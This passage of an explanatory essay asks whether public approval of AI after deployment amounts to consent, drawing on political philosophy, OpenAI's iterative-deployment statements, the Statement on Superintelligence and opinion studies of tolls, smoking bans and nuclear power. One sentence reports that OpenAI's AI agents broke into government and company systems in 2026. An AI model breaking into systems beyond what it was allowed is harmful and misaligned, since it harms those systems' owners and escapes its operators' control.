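# Does public acceptance of AI after deployment count as consent?

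## What would it mean for the public to have consented to AI?

Public consent to artificial intelligence (AI), a topic in political philosophy and technology policy, concerns when a population can be said to have agreed to the AI systems that companies and governments deploy around it. Consent is hard to judge because people often oppose a new technology or policy before it arrives and view it more favorably once it is in place. One view is that the later opinion is the public's real answer, since by then people know what they are judging. Another is that this answer comes too late, because the question was whether to go ahead.

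Deployment means putting a technology into real use among people, as distinct from building or testing it. Applied to AI, the reasoning from later opinion to permission runs like this:

1. Many people objected to AI systems before those systems came into general use.
2. Companies deployed the systems anyway.
3. Most people now use the systems or approve of them.
4. Therefore the public has consented to the deployment.
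5. Therefore the deployment was legitimate.

Each step of the argument is about something different. Step 1 is about people's opinion of something they had not yet tried, and step 2 is about who made a decision. Step 3 treats something people do and something they think as interchangeable. Step 4 is about consent, which is an act, and step 5 is about legitimacy, which is a right that belongs to the decision-maker rather than the public. The conclusion might still be true, but each move from one step to the next needs a further premise that the argument as stated leaves out.

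### One worker, seven terms

Suppose an insurance company installs a chatbot for drafting letters to customers. One of its clerks uses it every day because the company set her quota on the assumption that she would. She dislikes it but has never complained, and nobody asked her before installing it.

| Term | Meaning | The clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Operating a technology oneself | Yes, daily |
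| Acceptance | Living with a technology without active opposition, whether or not one approves of it | Yes |
| Approval | A favourable judgement of a technology, as a person might report in a survey | No |
| Consent | A free and informed act or decision by which a person gives up a claim against being treated in a certain way | No |
| Authorisation | A decision, by a procedure entitled to make it, that permits a deployment | Possibly, if her managers have the standing to choose office software |
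| Legitimacy | The right of a decision-maker to make a decision that binds or affects others | Open |
| Perceived legitimacy | People's belief that a decision-maker has that right, which surveys can measure | Possibly, if she thinks the choice was her employer's to make |

Suppose a clerk uses a chatbot at work that she dislikes and that nobody asked her about. A count of users would correctly include her as an adopter, and an opinion survey would correctly record her as a critic. A colleague who loves the chatbot, but whom nobody asked either, approves of it without having consented to it, just as a patient can think well of an operation without having agreed to undergo it.

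Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) give two conditions for consent in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, a philosophical analysis of computer systems that make decisions about people. The person must know enough to reach a well-considered decision, and must have reasonable alternatives. If the clerk's only alternative is to look for another job, the second condition is in doubt. Stone and Mittelstadt add that people cannot consent to something they are unaware of. This matters for step 3 because AI affects many people who never operate it and so are not counted in figures on use. A customer who receives one of the clerk's letters, or a job applicant whose form an algorithm sorts, may not know that a machine was involved.

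Unlike "the clerk consented", "the public consented" can mean two things. It can mean that individuals gave up their own claims, in which case a majority cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. It can also mean that the public decided as a body. "Authorisation" is a better word for that, and it requires a procedure, such as passing a statute or issuing a regulator's licence. A survey in which most people report approval establishes neither consent from every individual nor authorisation by the public.

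The last two rows of the table are the easiest to confuse. Stone and Mittelstadt complain that writers on automated systems often treat legitimacy as a matter of what the public believes, even though the public can be wrong. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron were all widely seen as upstanding until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such errors to be especially likely with automated systems, partly because people grow reluctant to re-examine an institution once it is part of daily life. They still think public belief can serve as a rough guide to legitimacy, and that campaigners can use it to put pressure on a company.

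Good results don't entitle companies to their power either. In one of their examples, you are a better investor than your impulsive friend and would manage the friend's money carefully and fairly, but you still aren't entitled to manage it. Similarly, people who like what AI does for them are judging how well companies have used their power, which leaves open who was entitled to it.

Deployment without consent may still be legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that different kinds of power need different kinds of justification, that consent is only one kind, and that many firms already have the authority they need. An insurer that sets premiums lawfully, for example, does not need new permission to set them with software. Stone and Mittelstadt are concerned with new relations of power, as when an outside supplier starts making policy choices that a court or public agency used to make. So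 the clerk's "no" in the consent row does not determine the answer in the legitimacy row.

### The developers' case for gradual release

Someone can favour early deployment without accepting any part of the five-step argument. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes the best-known case for early deployment, and its reasons are about safety and learning. It releases successively more capable systems to the public, a practice it calls iterative deployment.

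*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) traces iterative deployment to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI was nervous about releasing in full. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now calls that worry misplaced but credits it with leading the company to the strategy. In an early written defence, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse often took different forms from the ones its staff had feared most. When ChatGPT came out later that year, OpenAI presented it as the latest step in iterative deployment.

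OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) makes the broader social argument. (OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) The company argued that planning in a vacuum was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It said a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It would also let people "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". The company said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

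Later statements repeat these themes. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the policy's purposes are to understand safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and put the benefits of AI into people's hands. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, Altman says the policy was controversial at first but has become the industry standard. He defended it again on 18 November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into government systems and those of several companies. According to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed a New York Times report, Altman described the break-ins as lessons and said that contact with reality was the only way the company knew to make the technology safe.

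Consent is not among these reasons. The line about people working out what they want comes closest, but it describes how the public might form a view, not how it might give permission. In *Governance of superintelligence*, also from 2023, OpenAI said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight, and that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds and defaults for AI. It admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Altman wrote in April 2026 that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone. It would therefore be unfair to attribute the five-step argument to OpenAI, and fairer to complain that it released its systems without waiting for such a mechanism.

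*Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Altman as saying in October 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and the agency it gives people. Altman was saying what people ought to tolerate, not that they had agreed to it, and excluded catastrophic risks. Altman objected to tight restrictions because they would shut people out of power and control over their own future. This argument appeals to the freedom of users, so it is weaker for the victims of a scam or a hack, who may never have chosen to use AI.

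The doctrine makes later public opinion harder to interpret. If people form their intuitions through contact with AI, their opinions afterwards are better informed than before, but they are also partly a product of the decision they are used to judge.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The most prominent demand for public support before superintelligence is developed is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open statement launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in".

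This is narrower and stricter than a demand for consent before deployment. It is narrower because it does not cover existing chatbots, and the introduction to the text acknowledges that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. It is stricter because it applies to building the technology, not just releasing it. Approval that came only after someone had built superintelligence could not meet the second condition, so a signatory has to reject the five-step argument for superintelligence, whatever they think of it for other technologies.

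The signatories do not define buy-in or say whose support counts, how strong it must be, or whether a run of favourable polls would be enough or a legislature would have to vote. In the terms of the table, buy-in sounds closer to approval than to consent. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the stronger word, accusing technology companies of proceeding without "broad public consent". In the same release Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, says that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity whether this is acceptable, and that the institute did ask. The institute polled Americans. Aguirre is right that a company that never asked cannot claim to have received a yes, but a survey of opinion in one country is not a refusal by humanity. As evidence, the survey has the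 same weakness as step 3.

Not everyone who signed emphasizes permission. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, says in the release that the proposal simply requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. He says it is not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. A person could support this first condition, safety, and care little about the second, permission.

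The two camps have also moved closer together. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's position in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a laboratory would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they do not say what the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

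Both the signatories and OpenAI now want conditions on superintelligence. The signatories would stop development until the conditions hold, while OpenAI would continue up to each threshold. Both give the public a part in the decision, but neither text describes a procedure for this.

*Progress without Consent* (Obucic, Nurovic and Poturak, 2026) makes a broader complaint about AI already in use. It argues that companies are introducing a technology that transforms society, and are doing so without collective deliberation, legitimacy or consent. It also argues that decisions about the technology belong in the public sphere. But the paper treats consent and legitimacy as missing together, and Stone and Mittelstadt's insurer example shows that consent can be missing where legitimacy is not.

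### Which parts are fact and which are principle

Steps 1 to 3 are mostly questions of fact. Surveys can measure how many people objected to AI, how many use it now, and whether approval has risen as AI has spread. Psychologists can study why opinions shift after a change, and whether they would have shifted whatever the change was.

Step 4 depends partly on facts about what users knew and what they would have lost by refusing. It also depends on judgments about how much knowledge is enough and how large a loss still leaves refusal a reasonable option. A further question of principle is whether there can be tacit consent to AI, meaning consent inferred from conduct, such as using a chatbot, rather than from words. Another is whether subsequent consent, given after the act it applies to, can justify a decision that someone else has already made.

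Step 5 depends on whether a deployment of this kind needs the consent of the people it affects, or whether authorisation by a legislature or regulator would be enough. That is a question of principle, though one can look up whether any such body authorised the deployment. The facts alone could refute the argument, since step 3 fails if most people neither use AI nor approve of it. But even a poll in which every respondent approved of AI would not establish the argument, because it would leave open whether approval gives permission.

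## Do people come to approve of what they first opposed?

People often come to approve of a technology they first opposed, sometimes within months, but there are enough exceptions that nobody deploying an unpopular one can count on it. The best-documented case is a road toll.

### The Stockholm congestion charge

A congestion charge is a fee for driving in a busy part of a city at busy times. Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic leader, Annika Billström, promised not to introduce road tolls during the next term. The Social Democrats then needed the Green Party's support to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging in Stockholm. The national party pressed Billström, by now mayor, and she agreed to the trial. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, writes that the broken promise made an already unpopular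 idea even less popular. Of the newspaper articles on the subject, 39% were negative and 3% positive.

Opponents called for a referendum, confident that they would win. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed the idea, since people could then vote against the charge and still vote for the party. The referendum was scheduled for the day of the September 2006 general election, after the trial, and Eliasson considers this timing crucial. According to TUT-POL's *Congestion Charging in Stockholm*, a Harvard case study, Billström presented the trial as an experiment on which residents would have the final say.

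The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. On weekdays drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (roughly €1 to €2) each time they crossed the boundary of the inner city, up to 60 kronor a day. Traffic across the boundary settled at about 22% below its 2005 level, and congestion fell by 30 to 50%. The charges then stopped, seven weeks before the vote. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) reports that traffic rebounded at once but stayed 5 to 10% below the 2005 level. By September voters had seen their city with the charge and without it. Of the valid votes, 53% were for keeping the charge.

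On the same day, the centre-right alliance, which had opposed the charge, won the city. Hårsman and Quigley (2010), in *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing*, put its share of the municipal vote at 53.8%, up from 47.5% for the same parties in 2002. The alliance had promised to respect the referendum, and the charge returned in August 2007, with the revenue set aside for a new motorway bypass. Stockholm's voters had kept the charge but removed the party that broke its word to introduce it, though they may have had many other reasons for removing the party.

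Eliasson follows opinion through six surveys, each of which asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge.

| Survey | Stage | Area | Respondents | Would vote yes, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial decided, not begun | County | 1,600 | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | County | 1,600 | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | County | 1,600 | 53% |
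| 2007 | Charge permanent | City | 3,040 | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge permanent | City | 2,946 | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge permanent | Urban core of the county | 1,837 | 68% |

These are separate samples from slightly different areas, not one group followed over time. Eliasson found the differences between areas negligible. Where both could be compared, the city was about three points more favourable than the county. The 19-point jump also happened within a few months, which is far too fast for newcomers to the city to have caused it.

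Support fell by nine points between 2004 and 2005, just before the trial, so some of the later rise was a recovery from a low that the political fight had helped produce. The gain is 34 points if measured from 2005, but 25 if measured from 2004. Eliasson's figure of around 70% support by 2011 also leaves out the undecided, and with them included, 57% would have voted yes. Even so, this is a very large change in opinion about a tax.

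Eliasson's data offer little evidence that people came to support the charge because they saw it reduce traffic. Belief that the charge reduced congestion rose somewhat when it began, but by 2010 and 2011 it had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. It also more than tripled among the car owners who paid most often, from 15% to 53%. Eliasson concedes that respondents may have raised their standard for calling a benefit "large", but that could hardly explain why people who saw no benefit came to support the charge.

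Voters did care about what they personally gained and lost. Hårsman and Quigley compared the results from Stockholm's 461 voting precincts, with 483,832 valid votes, with a traffic model's estimates of how the charge had affected residents' journeys. Each extra minute saved per trip was associated with about seven percentage points more support, and each extra krona of cost per trip with about 1.7 points less. The two studies are compatible because gains and losses help explain who supported or opposed the charge at a given moment, but do much less to explain why nearly every group came to view it more favourably. Eliasson thinks a better explanation for that change is that a bitter moral argument had calmed down.

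Many people did not notice that they had changed their minds. In the 2006 survey, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive that year. When the 2007 survey asked about the same period, only 13% said so, although the share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 points. Eliasson concludes that respondents did not notice more than half of the change in their attitudes. They also underreported how much less they drove. Their accounts implied a fall of 5 to 10% in private car trips across the boundary, but the measured fall was about 30%. Because different people answered each survey, Eliasson inferred the forgetting from totals and did not observe it in individuals. Still, the finding is a good reason not to rely on people's memories of whether they once objected to something. A survey that asked today's users of a technology whether they had opposed it would probably undercount former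 opponents.

The 53% counted only the city's voters. Commuters from outside also paid the charge, although Eliasson points out that people living inside the boundary paid much more on average and got less of the time savings. About half of the neighbouring municipalities, annoyed that only the city would decide, held their own referendums, which had no legal force. Adding their votes to the city's gives a majority against the charge, but that count is skewed because only municipalities with centre-right majorities held these votes, and polls there already showed most people opposed. They also worded the question differently from the city. The rest of the county did not vote, so neither total measures what the region as a whole wanted.

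The most useful comparison for the view that experience changes minds is between Stockholm and cities that had no charge. Eliasson reports that attitudes in Helsinki and Lyon resembled those in Stockholm before the trial, and that the three populations were otherwise much alike. Only Stockholm's several years of living with a charge could explain its greater support. But by then Stockholm had also had a referendum, an agreement among all the parties, and a promise to spend the money on a road that motorists wanted. Eliasson suspects that these helped, and 15 points of the rise in support came after the referendum. Stockholm is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an unpopular measure stays in place and the public is never asked about it.

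### Bergen, where it worked once

In 1986, Bergen, in western Norway, became the first city in Europe to make drivers pay for roads through a ring of toll booths around the centre. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging*, a later study of the city, cites a newspaper poll from the time in which 13% were in favour of the ring and 54% against. A year later, 50% were in favour and 36.5% against. According to a 1988 analysis, opinion shifted because the queues people had feared at the booths never formed and the authorities could point to better roads. Opposition also softened in Oslo and Trondheim after they built toll rings, according to Hårsman and Quigley, but supporters never became a majority there.

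Thirty years later, on 1 February 2016, Bergen replaced its flat toll of 25 kroner with a toll of 45 kroner in the rush hour and 19 kroner at other times. The city council, the county council and the national parliament had all passed the change by comfortable majorities. The researchers commissioned five telephone surveys, two before the change and three after it, the last in February 2018. In each survey, between 600 and 639 residents, drawn at random from a telephone register, rated the scheme from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

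The average rating was 3.85 before the change and 3.78 after it, a difference well within chance. Yet by the study's estimate, the new toll saved drivers more than 7,000 hours of delay every day, and traffic fell by more than the planners had expected. In one respect this is better evidence than Stockholm's, because the researchers planned the surveys around the change and asked essentially the same question in the same city each time. Two years of follow-up should also have been long enough, since most of Stockholm's turnaround came within four months.

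The study's explanation is that Bergen had been arguing about tolls since 1986 and many residents had already taken sides. A protest movement called "Enough is enough!" had held street demonstrations and was planning to run for the city council. Local results may also have mattered. Support rose in the northern suburbs, where delays fell most, and dropped in the west, where drivers gained least, but the samples were too small to be sure. Still, if familiarity alone produced approval, it should have come easily in a city that had had toll booths for three decades.

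### Smoke-free bars and test-tube babies

Studies of smoking bans have measured support before and after the policy among the people it restricts. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. Fong's *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support* describes a telephone study of 769 adult smokers in Ireland and 416 in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet. The researchers went back to the same people, so they could detect changes of mind directly, which Stockholm's surveys could not do. Cancer Research UK's *Smoking ban gets strong backing from Irish smokers* (2006) reports that support for a total ban among the Irish smokers in the study rose from 45% to 77% for restaurants and from 13% to 46% for pubs. Despite the large shift on pubs, most smokers still did not support the ban there.

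In France, most smokers came to support smoke-free bars after an indoor smoke-free law took effect. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* found that smokers' support rose from 29% before the law to 61% at the first survey after it and 77% at the second, about five years after the law. Support among non-smokers rose from 62% to 88% over the same period, so the gap between the two groups narrowed.

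Support for smoke-free bars also rose in New Zealand after a ban took effect, but it had been rising before then. *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand* reports national surveys of 750 people in which smokers' support went from 22% in November 2004 to 42% in April 2005, just after the law took effect. Support in the whole population rose from 56% to 69%. That 69% was almost double the 2001 figure, so more than half of the rise since 2001 came before the law took effect. Without the earlier surveys, the whole rise would look like an effect of living with the ban.

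In both France and New Zealand, the ban already had substantial support before it began. Opinion changed most among a minority who stood to be inconvenienced. These are milder cases than Stockholm's, where the authorities went ahead despite opposition from about two thirds of those who had an opinion.

IVF (in vitro fertilisation), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, is a still milder case. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978, and until then nobody could judge the technique by its results. In *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, a retrospective for the polling company Gallup, Kiefer recalls that the technique caused much controversy that year on ideological and health grounds. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* uses IVF as an example of how fears of new medical technology can fade, and says Americans'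 acceptance grew as more people used it.

Later approval figures are high. In Australia, *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that approval of IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. In the United States, a 2024 Gallup poll of 1,024 adults, reported by the religion website Beliefnet, found that 82% considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% considered it morally wrong. But the Australian series starts three years after Louise Brown's birth and shows approval rising from an already high level, rather than a hostile public changing its mind. The critics of 1978 were loud, and people can easily misremember that as majority opposition. Approval has also not spread to everything IVF involves, since the same Gallup poll found Americans split over the morality of destroying frozen embryos left over from treatment.

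### Nuclear power in the United States

American opinion on nuclear power moved from support to opposition while the plants were running. Flynn's *Public Trust and the Future of Nuclear Power* cites Harris polls in which 63% of Americans favoured it and 19% opposed it in 1975. By 1988, 30% were in favour and 61% opposed. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who had reviewed three decades of such polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994, later wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that a large majority was in favour until the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. In his account, the public was then ambivalent for some years, until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 turned it against nuclear power. In March 1999, 60% were against building more plants and 26% were for it.

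Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, which drew on more than forty polls, shows that opposition was rising before the accident, so accidents don't fully explain why nuclear power failed to win acceptance as the Stockholm charge did. In October 1978 Harris found for the first time that most people (56% to 35%) would oppose a plant in their own community. The accident's first effect was large but partly temporary. Supporters of building more plants had outnumbered opponents by 26 points before it. Their lead fell to one point just afterwards, recovered to 19 points by August 1979 and stood at 12 in January 1980. A separate question in Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears* also shows a partial recovery. The share of people who wanted operations cut back until there were stricter rules rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% after the accident, fell to 55% in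 1980, and returned to 66% after Chernobyl.

Opinion has since recovered, though unevenly. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* tracks support for using nuclear energy as a source of electricity. In 1994, 57% were in favour. Opinion was evenly divided by 2001, and support then rose to a high of 62% in 2010. Riffkin's *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy* reports that 54% were opposed and 44% in favour in 2016. By March 2025 support was back at 61%. Someone judging in 1988 would have concluded that Americans had rejected nuclear power after living with it, while someone judging in 2010 would have concluded that they had accepted it, and in 2016 that they had rejected it again. Anyone who argues from later approval needs to specify how much later, and these figures give no clear reason to choose one date over another.

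The answer also depends on what the pollster asks. Rosa describes firm opposition in the 1990s, while Gallup found 57% in favour in 1994. Both can be right, because Rosa was looking at a question about building more plants. *Public Opinion on Energy Policy, 1974-2006*, by Bolsen and Cook, reports that in 2005, 64% opposed building more nuclear plants at that time, yet 54% favoured nuclear energy as one way of providing electricity. Support also depends on location. In Gallup (2026), 46% of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power and only 25% wanted less, but 53% would oppose a plant in their own area. People can be content with existing plants and still not want more, so approval of an existing deployment does not carry over to the next one.

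### The cases that drop out

We know what people thought of Stockholm's congestion charge, smoke-free laws and IVF years later partly because all three have lasted. When a government or company withdraws an unpopular technology, pollsters lose interest in it, and it is no longer counted among the things the public might have come to accept. This creates a selection problem, because the cases still available for study are not a fair sample of those that began.

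Suppose ten cities propose an unpopular toll. Four give up before it starts. Three introduce it but scrap it within a year because residents still hate it. The other three keep it, and most of their residents come to approve. A researcher who then studies only the cities with a toll will find majority approval in all three. But most residents came to approve in only three of the six cities that introduced a toll, and approval after introduction can't be measured in the four that never did.

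Road pricing has many such dropouts. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* criticises research on the subject for favouring the successes, and lists schemes that were stopped at various stages in Lyon, Hong Kong, Edinburgh, New York and Greater Manchester. Gothenburg's voters rejected their charge even after trying it. In nuclear power, Flynn counts more than 100 American reactor projects cancelled, postponed or mothballed after Three Mile Island, at a cost of more than $15 billion. The Rancho Seco plant in California closed after a referendum. The Shoreham plant in New York cost $5.5 billion and had a federal operating licence, but the state took it over before it opened, to dismantle it. Austrian voters stopped a finished nuclear plant from opening, and opposition has kept genetically modified crops out of most of Europe's fields.

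Selection also affects which cities try a congestion charge. A city with terrible traffic and good public transport has more reason to try one, and its residents have more reason to end up liking it. London put 300 extra buses into its charging zone before its charge began in 2003, and Stockholm added 197 for its trial. A city that copied the charge without adding buses could not assume that its residents would come to approve in the same way.

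Irish smokers did become more favourable to smoke-free pubs, and Stockholm's drivers did become more favourable to the congestion charge. But the list these cases come from leaves out most of the failures, so it is weak evidence for a general rule that people come to approve of what they first opposed. Someone who defends the deployment of AI by saying that the public always objects at first and approves in the end is relying on that rule.

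The missing cases could also help the other side. Edinburgh asked its voters before any trial, and only about a quarter of the electorate approved. Stockholm's support was not much higher just before its trial, at 34% of those with an opinion. Edinburgh's scheme never began, so there is no evidence on whether its residents would have come to like the charge, as Stockholm's did, or stayed opposed, as Bergen's did in 2016.

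## Why do attitudes change once something is in place?

Explanations for why support rises after a policy or technology arrives fall into two kinds. The first is that people learn. They expected something bad, saw that it did not happen, and changed their minds. The second is that people adjust to whatever exists, and would have warmed to something worse in much the same way. Both can happen at once, and a researcher can't distinguish them with only one poll from before the change and one from after.

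The two explanations lead to different predictions. If people learn about a policy's effects, their support should change over time as their beliefs do, and those who find the results worse than they expected should turn against it. If people adjust to the policy, support can rise within days, even among those who see no benefit.

Learning is the more flattering explanation, and it certainly accounts for some of the change. *Learning to accept welfare‑enhancing policies* (2020) points out that people who have never lived with a congestion charge don't know who will gain or lose from it, and that this uncertainty can block a policy that would leave people better off overall. Bergen's first toll ring fits this explanation, since the queues people had feared never formed. So does the fall in support for nuclear power after Three Mile Island, because people can also learn that something is worse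 than they thought.

### Preferring what already exists

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested for it by giving a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them first-year business students.

In one question, students chose how a highway safety commission should divide its research budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some saw four possible splits, none marked as current. Others read that the commission already used one of the four and could keep or change it. When no split was marked as current, 18% of students chose to spend 70% on cars and 30% on roads. When that split was the existing budget, 52% chose it, and when the existing budget was a different split, 16% did. The students weren't told why the commission had chosen its budget, so they had no particular reason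 to trust it.

The groups were small (the 18% is 5 students out of 28), but most of the other questions showed the same pattern. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers and summarised them in two equations. If N is the share of people who choose an option when nothing is the status quo, then:

- the share who choose it when it is the status quo is 0.17 + 0.83N
- the share who choose it when something else is the status quo is 0.83N

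An option that half of people would choose on neutral terms therefore gets about 59% as the status quo and about 41% as the challenger. Before rounding, the difference between the two equations is always 17 percentage points, however popular the option is. Support for the Stockholm charge rose by a similar amount, 19 points, when its trial began. This may be a coincidence, since the students were making hypothetical choices with no money at stake, and it doesn't explain Stockholm's later gains in support. But it suggests that support can shift that much without people learning anything new.

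When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained the result to the students, most accepted that the group had shown the bias but were slightly sceptical that they had shown it themselves. Asking people whether they like something only because they are used to it is therefore unlikely to reveal whether that is the reason.

The finding has mostly held up. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, a preregistered study, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias in the questions about the safety budget, an investment and a job offer, but little or no sign of it in a question about the colour of a new car. They suggest this is because changing a car's colour costs nothing and holds no surprises, while someone who changes jobs has to leave friends and may dislike the new place. If that is right, part of what looks like bias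 is reasonable caution. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had tried to rule out the costs of switching, but people may have imagined some anyway.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, is one explanation for the bias. Before a city introduces a toll, drivers see the payment as a loss and the faster journey as a gain, so the toll looks like a bad deal. Once they are used to the toll, they see scrapping it as losing the faster journey and gaining the money, so that looks like a bad deal too. Their attitudes can change this way even if the toll and the traffic stay the same.

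Another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions shows how large the effect can be. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older office building and a newer, better located one, with the new landlord paying for the move. Those in the older building would accept a rent increase of about 10% of the higher rent, on average, to move to the newer one. Those already in the newer building wanted about 22% off their rent to leave it, which means they valued the better office roughly twice as much as those in the older building did.

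Existence bias is simpler because it requires no comparison between gains and losses. People take something's existence as a sign that it is good, and long existence as a stronger sign. Newswise's *Longer is better* describes five studies by the psychologist Scott Eidelman and his colleagues Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall, in which people judged a policy, medical practice, painting or tree more favourably the longer it was said to have existed. This rule of thumb makes some sense for medical practices, since people do abandon some of the bad ones, but it is harder to justify for paintings.

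Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a strong feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, as its cause becomes familiar. A driver who is furious about a new toll may pay it a year later without thinking about it, but the driver's pleasure in a faster journey fades too. Adaptation is a poor explanation for enthusiasm because it moves people towards indifference. It can turn opposition into acceptance without increasing approval.

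### Making the best of it

Rationalisation means coming to see a situation in a better light because one expects to be stuck with it. Unlike simply getting used to something, it has a motive, which is to avoid the discomfort of living with something one thinks is bad and can't change. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, argued that events seem more desirable as they come to seem more likely. On that view, rationalisation can start well before a policy takes effect.

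Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, asked whether there is a further jump when the policy actually arrives. The psychologist Kristin Laurin ran three studies, each timed around the date of a real event. The details below come from two summaries, Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) and Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*

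| Event | Participants | When they answered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles | Residents who responded to Facebook advertisements | Some on the Tuesday before the ban, others on the Tuesday after | Those who answered afterwards saw the ban as less inconvenient and less of a threat to people's rights |
| Ontario's ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios | 248 smokers | Everyone once before the ban, then again either just before or just after it began | Those who answered again after the ban gave a lower figure for how much of their smoking had been in the banned places |
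| Donald Trump's inauguration as US president | 621 Americans, a nationally representative sample | December 2016, the week before the inauguration, and within days after it | Attitudes towards his presidency became more positive |

The San Francisco study is the weakest of the three, because different people answered before and after the ban. The Ontario study followed the same smokers. Those who answered a second time just before the ban gave much the same figures as they had the first time, so answering twice did not produce the change. Laurin interprets the change as smokers adjusting their memories to make the law seem less of a burden. They may also have been reluctant to admit to a habit that had just become illegal, which would give the same result.

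The inauguration study is the hardest to explain by learning. Trump had been president for only a few days, so people could have learned little about how he would govern. Attitudes toward him improved whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him. They also improved among people who had wanted another candidate and among people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. Attitudes seemed to improve because the presidency had come to feel more real to people. Laurin described this change as rationalization rather than a rational response.

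The size of the change is harder to judge. According to the Association for Psychological Science, people were nearly twice as likely to report more positive attitudes after the inauguration as before it. But for those who viewed the presidency negatively, the improvement could be slight enough to leave them still opposed. The ceremony's appeals to national unity could also have produced some goodwill. And because the last survey came within days of the inauguration, it can't show whether the change lasted.

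Laurin concludes that polls about any proposed initiative will overestimate the opposition that emerges once it takes effect. That is too strong, since support in Bergen did not rise after the 2016 toll change. The Association for Psychological Science itself reports mixed results for American court rulings. Support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion, but the decision that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide produced a smaller shift.

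### When people think they can still stop it

Psychologists have also found the opposite of rationalisation, called reactance, in which people resist a restriction on their freedom and value that freedom more because it is under threat. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the response depends on certainty, with people coming to accept a restriction that is sure to take effect and resisting one that might not.

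In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated how much they would support lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

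Students who thought the law was certain viewed it more favourably than the control group did, and students who thought it was only likely viewed it less favourably. The second difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Both differences were larger and significant among students who drove often, but neither appeared among those who seldom drove, as one would expect if people only rationalise or resist rules that affect them.

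Another possible explanation is that students assumed a law certain to pass must be a good one, and a law still facing a vote must have something wrong with it. Laurin and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 258 Americans. Half read about a US ban on using a phone while driving, and half read about the same ban in India. If people were inferring the law's quality from its chances of passing, the country should not have mattered.

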